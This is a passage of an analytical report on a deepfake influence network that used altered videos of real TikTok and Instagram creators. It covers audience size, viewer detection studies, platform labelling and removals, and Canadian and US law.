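| Pro-Trump avatars: at least 304 on TikTok | AI-generated speakers with one-sided messages | Unclear | Unknown, "spammers" according to TikTok |

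Stolen Faces' messages resemble those of the Facebook pages, and like the tariff accounts, it has no visible income. Neither similarity links it to the people behind those networks. The Facebook operators worked largely from Vietnam, which would fit the nightly lull, but tens of thousands of other businesses in the region would fit it too.

### What would settle the purpose

A record of payments would be the best evidence, as the case of Tenet Media shows. The company published political commentary by well-known North Americans, and its YouTube channel drew 15 million views in a year, according to Ross and colleagues. Nobody could have worked out from the commentators' voices or working hours that Russia was funding the company. The funding came to light in 2024, when American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT over the payments.

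A transfer from a political client to whoever ran the Stolen Faces accounts would be evidence of paid influence, while regular payouts from a platform would be evidence of a commercial motive. TikTok and Instagram could check their own payouts quickly, and could also check whether anyone had paid to promote the videos. Ross and colleagues asked YouTube for the same information about the Alberta channels, and for their ownership histories. Paying to show separatist videos in Alberta in the week before the referendum would be hard to explain as a software test. Investigators would learn less from finding no paid promotion, since most short videos spread through free recommendations.

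The operators' next steps would also help distinguish between the explanations. If they were building audiences, they should eventually rename the accounts, delete the political videos or start advertising something. If they were testing a product, it should appear for sale, perhaps with sample videos that share the network's format and typing errors. A political client would have reason to pay for more videos before the next important vote. TikTok's removals make this harder to observe, because researchers can't see what the operators would have done with the removed accounts. They would have to look for replacement accounts that use the same clips and scripts, and for any that escaped removal.

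Outsiders sometimes learn an operation's purpose through a leak, as in the hack of the start-up that Malherbe described. A leaked customer list or written instructions from the Stolen Faces operators could quickly reveal the network's purpose, which is still unclear from the 3,201 videos.

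## Who watched and whether viewers noticed

The network drew millions of plays with very few followers. Steel and colleagues counted 16,055 Canadian and 14,467 American followers on TikTok. These made up more than half of the total, so the total must be below about 61,000. TikTok accounted for about 18 million of the 22.1 million plays, a minimum of almost 300 per follower.

Followers could not have produced that many plays. Even if all 3,201 videos had appeared on TikTok, the average account would have posted about 12. If 61,000 followers had each watched every video from the account they followed, that would have made roughly 760,000 plays, about 4% of TikTok's total. Some people replay videos, and the accounts with the most followers may have posted more than the others, but these effects would have to be enormous to account for the rest.

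Most of the plays therefore probably came from recommendations. TikTok opens on a feed of videos chosen for each user, many from accounts they don't follow. This is an inference, because plays without followers can also come from shared links, searches and paid promotion, or be bought.

Recommendations can give an obscure account an audience, but these videos averaged about 6,900 plays, and most were not hits. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* similarly reports that most fake images came from little-known accounts and reached few people. The most realistic images in that study were rare but drew more engagement than most of the other political images.

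### From plays to people

The number of viewers depends on how many of the videos each person saw. The audience was about 11 million people if each accounted for two plays, or about 1.1 million if each accounted for 20. TikTok tends to show people more of what they have already watched, so someone interested in tariffs could easily have seen dozens of these videos. Plays also include viewers who swiped away after a second, so a play of Raven's 200-second reel may mean that someone saw very little of it.

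After adjusting for the United States' population, which is about eight times Canada's, Canadians were about nine times as likely as Americans to follow one of the accounts. That fits the videos' focus on Canada. But the followers' countries are only a rough guide to where viewers lived. Most viewers arrived through recommendations, those who chose to follow an account were a small and unusual group, and some followers may be fake accounts.

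That autumn, French researchers also could not see what appeared on TikTok users' screens. CEPREMAP's *Violences sur TikTok* (2026) examined nearly a million public videos about protests in France, with 16 billion views between them. To learn which videos users had seen, the researchers asked them to donate their TikTok histories. Histories from a representative group of Canadians would show how many had come across the Stolen Faces videos, and how often. This could work even after the removals, as long as researchers kept the videos' ID numbers.

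Some people may have heard the network's claims without playing its videos. DFRLab documented that after the 2025 deepfake of Mark Carney announcing new rules for cars, TikTok influencers repeated the false claims to their own followers. The network's play count would leave out anyone who heard about the fabricated Trump ultimatum that way.

### What the comments show

About 6.3% of the comments on the network's videos raised the possibility of a fake, a bot or propaganda, according to Guglielminetti's summary in Mon Carnet.

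The figure combines three suspicions, and only the first is clearly about the video. Someone who calls Raven's reel propaganda may still believe Ashley Hetherington is speaking, and "bot" is a common insult for real people with unpopular opinions. The share of commenters who noticed the altered face could therefore be well below 6.3%.

People can also be suspicious of a fake for the wrong reasons. *How easy it is to manipulate us*, a Ukrainian analysis of comments on humorous TikTok deepfakes, found that 12% of commenters attacked a video without noticing the deepfake. They thought the trench was a film set. Some pointed out that Bakhmut has no sand, and others that the hands were too clean.

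Comments on the same creators' genuine videos would be a useful comparison. If 2% of those comments also allege fakery or propaganda, about two percentage points of the 6.3% may be ordinary abuse and guesswork.

The sample size also matters. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, an earlier study of scam advertisements by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, analysed 770 comments. In a random sample of that size, 6.3% would be about 49 comments, with a margin of error of a little under two percentage points. The margin would be wider if most of the comments came from a few popular videos, because people who read each other's comments tend to raise the same suspicions.

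The other 93.7% of comments do not show that their writers believed the videos, because a person can recognise a fake and still want to argue about tariffs. Even less is known about viewers who did not comment, and the French collection contains only about one comment for every 3,600 views. A viewer who spots a fake may swipe past it, report it or see that somebody else has already pointed it out. The operators could also have deleted warnings, since both TikTok and Instagram let account holders remove comments from their own videos.

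A few warnings can still inform many readers. If one in 16 comments raised a suspicion and these comments were spread randomly across videos, a video with 20 comments would have about a 73% chance of containing at least one. They probably clustered, leaving some videos with several warnings and many with none.

Some of the comments may be fake. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that works with the alliance, tested the market for fake comments by buying them for advertisements. Sellers delivered 340% of the expected number on Instagram within 72 hours, but only about 25% on X and 21% on YouTube. Facebook and TikTok resisted more strongly. Results may differ for ordinary videos.

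Operators who bought comments would presumably want friendly ones, which would make real viewers seem less suspicious than they were. For example, if 63 of 1,000 comments raised a suspicion and 300 of the others were fake, the share among the 700 real comments would be 9%, compared with 6.3% of all comments.

Even genuine comments can be a poor guide to public opinion. Before Alberta's referendum, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) found in *Alberta's Referendum, Online* that 114 accounts had attracted about half of all engagement with the subject on five platforms. Those supporting independence outperformed those opposing it by about eight to one. Polls at the time showed that about two-thirds of Albertans wanted to stay in Canada, and in October about three-quarters of voters chose to stay.

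### Cole Bennett's followers

Some viewers notice fakes, and a few tell the person whose face they recognise. Cole Bennett, a political commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers, learned this way about the fakes he described to Serapio.

Serapio's article does not connect those videos to the 293 accounts, but Bennett's experience is still useful evidence of how people discover this kind of fake. His followers knew his voice and opinions, and some may have remembered the original video. Those who wrote to him had noticed the fakes, but anyone who thought the videos were real would have had no reason to send them, so his experience cannot show what proportion of viewers were fooled.

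A recommendation feed mostly shows a fake to people who do not follow the creator. A Canadian who had never seen Hetherington would not know what she sounds like or that she usually talks about dating, and would have to notice something wrong with the video itself to recognize the fake.

### How well people spot altered videos

People are often good at spotting deepfakes when a researcher asks them to look for them. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 people 30 clips of politicians and newscasters talking, half of them fake. Participants could replay a clip before deciding whether it was real, and then had to explain their decision. The 31 participants without hearing loss caught 87% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11% of the real clips.

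Lip-sync fakes were harder to spot than face swaps. Together, the 80 participants caught 81.5% of the lip-sync fakes and 88.6% of the face swaps. Forty-nine of them were deaf or hard of hearing or used cochlear implants.

The experiment also suggests how watching without sound affects a viewer's ability to spot fakes. When only the voice was fake, hearing participants caught 90% of the clips and deaf participants caught 41%. When both the voice and the picture were fake, as in the Stolen Faces videos, deaf participants caught 85%, nearly as many as hearing participants. The deaf participants said they concentrated on the mouth, which someone idly watching a muted phone might not do.

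Zong and colleagues got a very different result. Their ten participants, aged 21 to 27, correctly classified 92% of real videos but only 35% to 37% of lip-sync fakes, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Ten people are too few to establish a rate for the public, but the result is a good reason not to treat 81.5% as that rate either. The two teams used different lip-sync software and different footage, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

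Other recent results fall in between. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence did little to show when a fake had fooled them. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) asked 24 people whether the speaker in a video was really the person named. They were right about 73% of the fakes.

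TikTok users scrolling through a feed would probably catch fewer fakes, because they haven't been told that half of the videos are fake or been asked to explain their judgments. But they may have clues that the experiments removed. Raven's reel repeats the same gestures for more than three minutes, while Pasternak's clips lasted 11 or 23 seconds, and the researchers had discarded fakes with obvious faults.

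Being suspicious of every video would not solve the problem, because most videos in a feed are real. If 20 of every 1,000 videos were fake, someone as accurate as Pasternak's hearing participants would catch about 17 of them but wrongly flag about 110 real ones. About six in seven accusations would therefore be made against real creators.

### Whether fake videos change minds

Whether viewers notice a fake does not determine whether they believe its claim. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments to test whether people can recognise a deepfake and still believe what it claims. In one, an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, seemed to confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. In another, a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw an actor's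 real performance and others saw a deepfake with the same script.

Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the percentage who then judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
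| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the deepfakes were about as convincing as the real videos. Specific warnings helped, but about half of the people who saw a deepfake still relied on it. Of the 30 people in the influencer experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 15 still used it as evidence that the influencer had eaten meat.

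The experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Palmer is fictional, so participants had no other information about her, and some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, whereas Canadians who heard about a 48-hour ultimatum could compare it with the news. The experiments also measured belief in one simple fact a few minutes after the video. Changing someone's opinion of Carney or of Alberta's independence is likely to be harder.

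Trust in the speaker may add to the effect. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants judged a deepfake of a witness to be more reliable when the researchers had described the witness as credible, but they were no less likely to think the video was fake. If the same is true of creators, using a respected creator's face would make a false claim more convincing without making the fake harder to spot.

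Real creators can change political attitudes when people follow them for months. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. Researchers paid participants through quizzes to start following either progressive-minded creators or creators who almost never discussed politics. The progressive-minded creators moved their new followers' policy attitudes to the left and made them more politically engaged. More than two-thirds of younger Canadians engage with influencers' political content, according to CFJC Today's *Influencers have more reach on 5 major platforms than news media, politicians* (2025).

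Stolen Faces could not easily have reproduced those conditions, because few people followed its accounts and its messages promoted opposing views. Covert persuasion can also fail even when it goes on for weeks, as the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) showed. The network may have had a better chance of spreading a false claim than of converting anyone to a cause, though neither experiment tested deepfakes of creators.

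Steel and colleagues did not measure the network's effect on beliefs or votes. Alberta's separatists lost by about 50 percentage points, so the videos almost certainly did not decide the result, but they could have moved a small number of people in either direction, too few to detect from the vote totals.

Researchers could measure belief in the ultimatum story more directly by surveying Canadians on whether they had heard that Trump gave Canada 48 hours to comply, and whether they thought it was true. They would also need to ask about a similar story that nobody had posted, because some people say they remember stories they never saw. If many more people recognised the network's story than the unposted one, and recognition was highest among TikTok users, that would be good evidence that the falsehood had spread.

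## How the platforms labelled and removed the videos, and what the law covers

Viewers who don't recognise a creator can still learn that a video is fake from an AI label, a notice that the uploader or the platform adds to the post. Steel and colleagues report that TikTok labelled only 4% of the network's videos built on real creators' footage. It labelled 92% of videos with AI avatars, according to Guglielminetti's summary in Mon Carnet.

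None of the videos disclosed AI use, so TikTok must have added these labels itself. It labelled most of the videos with avatars but almost none of those with altered creators. A single rate for the whole network would hide that difference. For example, if a quarter of the TikTok videos had shown avatars, TikTok would have labelled about 26% overall.

Neither figure covers Instagram, so both leave out the fakes of Ashley Hetherington and Andrei Jikh.

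### How a video gets a label

The simplest way to label an AI-generated video is for the uploader to disclose that it was made with AI. TikTok has required this for realistic AI-generated images, audio and video for several years, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The rule works for honest uploaders who need a reminder, but someone impersonating a creator has good reason to ignore it.

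A platform can also look for origin data, which some AI programs embed in the files they produce. This may be a watermark or metadata, a written record attached to the file. Metadata is easy to lose. For example, a screen recording of a video is a new file that doesn't carry over the original's metadata. A watermark may survive screen recording, but the platform has to be able to read it.

*TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes a checker that TikTok now offers to the public. Anyone can upload a file, and the checker looks for watermarks and metadata from apps made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, such as CapCut and Dreamina. Someone with a saved copy of a Stolen Faces video could try it, and a positive result would be a useful clue to the operators' tools. A negative result would mean very little, because the checker can't identify anything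 made with other companies' software.

Without disclosure or origin data, the platform has to rely on a detector, and run it on an enormous number of uploads.

### Why TikTok may have missed the altered footage

The two labelling rates don't show why TikTok did so much better with avatars, but the most obvious inference is that an avatar video is entirely synthetic, so a detector can find signs of AI nearly anywhere in the picture. In a lip-sync deepfake, it would find them only around the mouth. Zong and colleagues' detector had the same difficulty with whole faces.

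Alternatively, the operators may have made the avatars with software that adds a watermark and the lip-sync fakes with software that doesn't. TikTok could then have labelled 92% of the avatar videos by reading the watermarks, without detecting anything in the picture. If so, the gap would reflect the operators' choice of tools more than the difficulty of detecting altered footage. Researchers with the original files could check the avatar videos for origin data, although TikTok's processing may have removed some of it from the public copies.

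TikTok may also have chosen a cautious cutoff to avoid labelling real footage as AI-generated. People use AI to clean up sound, smooth their skin and translate their own speech, and many would object to a label suggesting that their videos were fake. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would mislabel 100,000 of every ten million. Meta has had a similar problem on Instagram and Facebook. In September 2024 it announced that it would move the label into a post's menu when AI had only edited the content, and keep it in plain view when AI had generated all of it. This spares photographers who retouch a picture, but a real video in which AI has redrawn the speaker's mouth is also edited content, so its label could move to the menu too.

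TikTok missed an opportunity to review the accounts whose avatar videos it labelled. Each label meant that TikTok had detected AI the uploader hadn't disclosed, which for a realistic avatar already broke its rules. An account that does this repeatedly warrants a review. If the same accounts also posted altered videos of creators, a review prompted by the avatars could have found those too.

Better labelling would have given viewers only limited help. Viewers who see an "AI-generated" label learn how the video was made, but still have to work out whether Hetherington ever said the words. Even specific warnings often failed in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. Inconsistent labelling may also do some harm, because viewers who often see labels on avatars could assume an unlabelled creator is real.

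### The removals

All of the accounts were last known to be active on 11 November. Steel and colleagues published their report on 12 November, and CTV News reported TikTok's statement about the removals the next day. Their report very probably prompted the removals, since the earliest accounts had been posting for three months by then.

It is unclear how many of the 257 TikTok accounts the company removed, whether any came back, or what Meta did about the 36 on Instagram.

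TikTok may have removed some of the network's accounts before the researchers could find them. The researchers searched for captions and titles on live posts, so the 293 accounts they found, all still active, might not include one that TikTok had removed in September.

TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created, according to *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). That is roughly 154,000 removals a day, or 257 accounts in less than three minutes. These totals are a poor measure of how well a platform handles a network like Stolen Faces, because crude spam accounts are much easier to catch in large numbers and the totals leave out every fake account that TikTok missed.

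An earlier outside investigation, by the BBC and Riddance, prompted TikTok in March 2026 to ban about 20 accounts that used sexualised AI avatars of Black women without disclosure, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* examines 383 largely automated TikTok accounts, some of which escaped moderation for months while posting content that TikTok's terms prohibit.

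Removing a video doesn't necessarily remove its copies. DFRLab found four posts with other versions of the 2025 deepfake of Mark Carney still on TikTok after the video was removed. It had also spread to X, Facebook and Instagram, where TikTok can't remove it.

Meta also struggled to remove fraudulent advertising pages during the 2025 federal election campaign. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* reports that Meta had removed 41% of the pages researchers had identified by the morning of 24 April, and 55% by the end of that day. Slightly altered deepfakes of Carney reappeared over several days.

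The same study tested whether a small AI model that runs on consumer hardware could have flagged the advertisements. The model correctly identified 94% of them as political and 90% as showing politicians. This is good evidence that Meta could have done more about the fake Carney advertisements. It is weaker evidence about Stolen Faces, because a politician's face in an advertisement is suspicious in itself, while a creator talking to the camera is normal on TikTok.

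### When a complaint fails

A creator can report a fake, but the platform may not act on the first report. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which a Scottish Labour councillor seemed to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review and it stayed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026).

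Both people appealed, and the case reached the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The board ordered Meta to remove the video on 17 September 2026, about ten months after it first appeared. It also ordered Meta to remove a video mocking a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

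The councillor's video and the photo album that contained it had received more than 5,000 views, roughly as many as the average Stolen Faces video. If low view counts helped make the councillor's complaint a low priority, complaints about most of the network's videos would have been low priorities too. A system that ranks complaints one video at a time does not account for the combined scale of 161 videos, each with modest views, that repeat the same invented ultimatum.

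Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, documented another failed complaint in 2025, this time on TikTok. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool, had complained about deepfakes that showed him recommending supplements. TikTok at first decided that some of them didn't break its rules, and took about six weeks to remove them all. As with the creators in Stolen Faces, his face was real and only he could say with certainty that the words weren't his.

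### TikTok's likeness detection tool

On 20 November, a week after the removals, TikTok announced the worldwide launch of a tool that helps people find possible deepfakes of themselves. According to CP24, the tool is open to politicians and accounts with many TikTok followers, and will roll out gradually. Kitson mentions only politicians and government officials, possibly because they were to get it first.

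Users must first verify their identity with a certified outside company. They then receive alerts about suspicious videos or accounts and can report them directly to TikTok's staff. In an earlier test with a small group of US creators, a company called Jumio checked an identity document and a live selfie, according to RouteNote's *TikTok tests AI deepfake detection to help creators protect their likeness*. TikTok said it doesn't keep the documents and uses the facial data only to look for matches and unauthorised uses, Net Influencer reported.

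Face matching should work well against lip-sync deepfakes. Raven's reel shows Hetherington's real eyes, hair and head shape, which make her easy to recognise even though they also make the reel hard to identify as AI. The alerts would also include innocent reposts, but she could sort those out quickly because she knows what she said.

The tool's usefulness depends on which videos it searches. RouteNote describes the US test as a search of AI-generated content. If that meant content TikTok had already identified as AI-generated, the tool would have missed up to 96% of the altered creator videos, because TikTok hadn't labelled them. Net Influencer describes a search of newly uploaded content, which would be much more useful but would still miss anything posted before the creator signed up. A creator who joined on 20 November, for example, would not have been alerted to videos posted in the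 previous three months.

Cole Bennett might have enough followers to qualify for TikTok's tool, but many of the 226 people whose faces the network used might not, depending on where TikTok sets the minimum. A creator who is famous on YouTube but has a small TikTok account could also be left out, even though an impersonator can take footage from anywhere. The tool also doesn't cover fakes on Instagram.

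YouTube introduced a similar tool in October 2025. Users must be over 18 and provide government identification and a short video of their face, but a channel's managers and editors can review the matches. That would suit a creator with staff, since reviewing alerts could become a regular chore. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* explains that a match doesn't guarantee removal, because YouTube makes exceptions for parody and satire. These exceptions protect comedians who imitate politicians, but an impersonator could also invoke them to argue against removal.

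### Canadian election and platform law

Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act received royal assent in June 2026, two months before the network began posting. Serapio lists it among the federal government's steps against deepfakes and disinformation, along with more money for a foreign ministry unit that exposes foreign campaigns.

Canada's federal election law is a poor fit for this case because none of the four votes that autumn was a Canadian federal election. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta write the rules for their own elections and referendums, and the midterms came under American law. Most of the network's plays also went to videos about the trade war, which was not up for a vote.

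Another difficulty is that the impersonation offence in the Canada Elections Act, the main federal election statute, has traditionally covered people who pose as election officials, candidates or party representatives, and Hetherington is none of these. A fake of Carney during a federal campaign might well qualify.

In 2024, Parliament created a broader offence when it rewrote the law now called the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act. The Act makes it a crime to act deceptively for, or in association with, a foreign entity in order to influence a political process in Canada, including an election or referendum. A "foreign entity" means a foreign state or someone acting for one. The offence could apply if a foreign government had hired the operators, but not if they were a private business testing its software. Prosecutors would need evidence about clients and payments, which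 nobody has produced.

The proposed Safe Social Media Act was at the committee stage in mid-November, Serapio reports, so it imposed no duties on TikTok or Instagram while the network was active, and Parliament could still change it. An earlier federal bill, the Online Harms Act of 2024, lapsed in January 2025. It would have made large platforms reduce the risk from seven kinds of harmful content, including sexual deepfakes, the bullying of children and incitement to violence. A fake video of a creator discussing tariffs would not have fitted any of the seven. The new act would help the people in the Stolen Faces videos only if it covered the non-sexual impersonation of adults, or fake accounts in general.

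European Union rules requiring labels on deepfakes began to apply in August 2026, according to CP24. A similar law in Canada would make it illegal to omit the disclosures that TikTok already requires, but operators in Asia who ignored TikTok's rule would probably ignore the law too. The law would have more effect if it also required makers of lip-sync software to mark its output.

### What a creator can claim

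Copyright is probably the most practical claim, although it protects the video and not the face. A creator who films herself normally owns the footage, and copying a substantial part of it without permission infringes copyright in both Canada and the United States. Raven's reel took its entire picture from Hetherington's video. If an employer or production company owns the footage, the creator would have to ask that owner to complain.

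Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that wants protection from liability must remove the material promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can object and have it restored, but must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. Anonymous operators on another continent are unlikely to do that. Canada's Copyright Act only requires a host to forward the notice to the uploader and keep records that could identify them. Canadians can still use the platforms' own copyright forms, which lead to removals in practice.

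A creator could report a dozen or so fakes in an afternoon. Finding them is much harder, particularly when the accounts use invented names.

Canadian creators also have moral rights under copyright law, which let an author object when someone distorts a work in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation. Making a non-political creator appear to give separatist speeches is a plausible example. American law has no equivalent for videos.

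Laws on likeness deal more directly with the stolen face, but they vary from place to place, and many cover only commercial use.

| Place | What the law covers | Fit with Stolen Faces |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Using a person's name or portrait to promote goods or services | Poor, because the videos had no visible product |
| Quebec | Using a person's name, image, likeness or voice for anything other than legitimately informing the public | Good, because fabricated speech is hard to call legitimate information |
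| California | By statute, using a likeness on products or to sell something, with broader protection in case law | Uncertain |
| Tennessee | Knowingly making a person's likeness or voice available without authorisation, subject to free-speech exceptions | Fairly good |

The network's lack of visible income therefore protects its operators from some of these claims. Someone who used Hetherington's face to sell vitamins would be easier to sue in British Columbia than someone who used it to spread lies about a trade war.

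A creator could also sue for defamation, but she would have to show that the fake speech damaged her reputation. Complaining about job losses isn't disgraceful, so claims over many of the scripts might fail. Courts in Ontario and many US states also recognise a claim for placing someone in a false light, which covers highly offensive misrepresentations even if they aren't defamatory. A lifelong federalist might have such a claim if a deepfake presented her as an Alberta separatist.

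All of these lawsuits need a defendant. A court can order a platform to hand over an account's registration details, but those may lead only to a VPN or to whoever sold the account. Even if the creator identified the person responsible and won, they would have to enforce the judgment abroad. Suing the platform is difficult in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects it from liability for what users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers state laws on likeness.

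In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims of sexual deepfakes a faster remedy by requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Extending that deadline to political deepfakes would help creators, but it would also give politicians a quick way to suppress satire and genuine recordings that embarrass them. A narrower version could cover only videos that present invented speech as real, but someone would still have to decide within 48 hours whether a video qualified.

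### Data access and matching old footage

The researchers ask for better access to platform data, according to Guglielminetti's summary. In this case, only TikTok and Meta hold the device and payment records that could show who ran the accounts. Faster access might also have exposed the network while it was still small.

Platforms have some good reasons to be careful about sharing data with outside researchers. In the 2010s an academic collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Follower lists and viewing histories can reveal a person's politics, and most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong. Detailed data on how a platform catches fake accounts could help operators avoid detection. Companies also have a less respectable reason to withhold data, since researchers tend to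 find things that embarrass them.

Much of the information Stolen Faces researchers need doesn't involve viewers. TikTok could disclose how many of the 257 accounts shared a device and how many it had already removed, without naming anyone. It could also give approved researchers an archive of the deleted videos. Twitter published archives of this kind for several years from 2018, covering accounts it had linked to state-backed operations. Without such an archive, TikTok's removals protect the public but also destroy much of the publicly available evidence.

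The commentator Mohit Rajhans told Serapio that he wants governments and social media companies to share information more closely and to use surveillance technology to find those responsible. That could identify operators outside researchers could not reach. It could also expose anonymous critics of a government, so it would need stricter limits than a release of deleted deepfakes.

Platforms could also use software to compare new uploads with the videos they already hold and look for the same picture with different speech, as Steel and colleagues did by hand. Dubbed translations and jokes would also match, so a person would need to review the results or ask the original creator. The comparison would catch only footage that the platform had on file. Hetherington's original was already on TikTok when Raven copied it, but Raven posted the fake on Instagram, so TikTok and Meta would have to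 share their records to find it.
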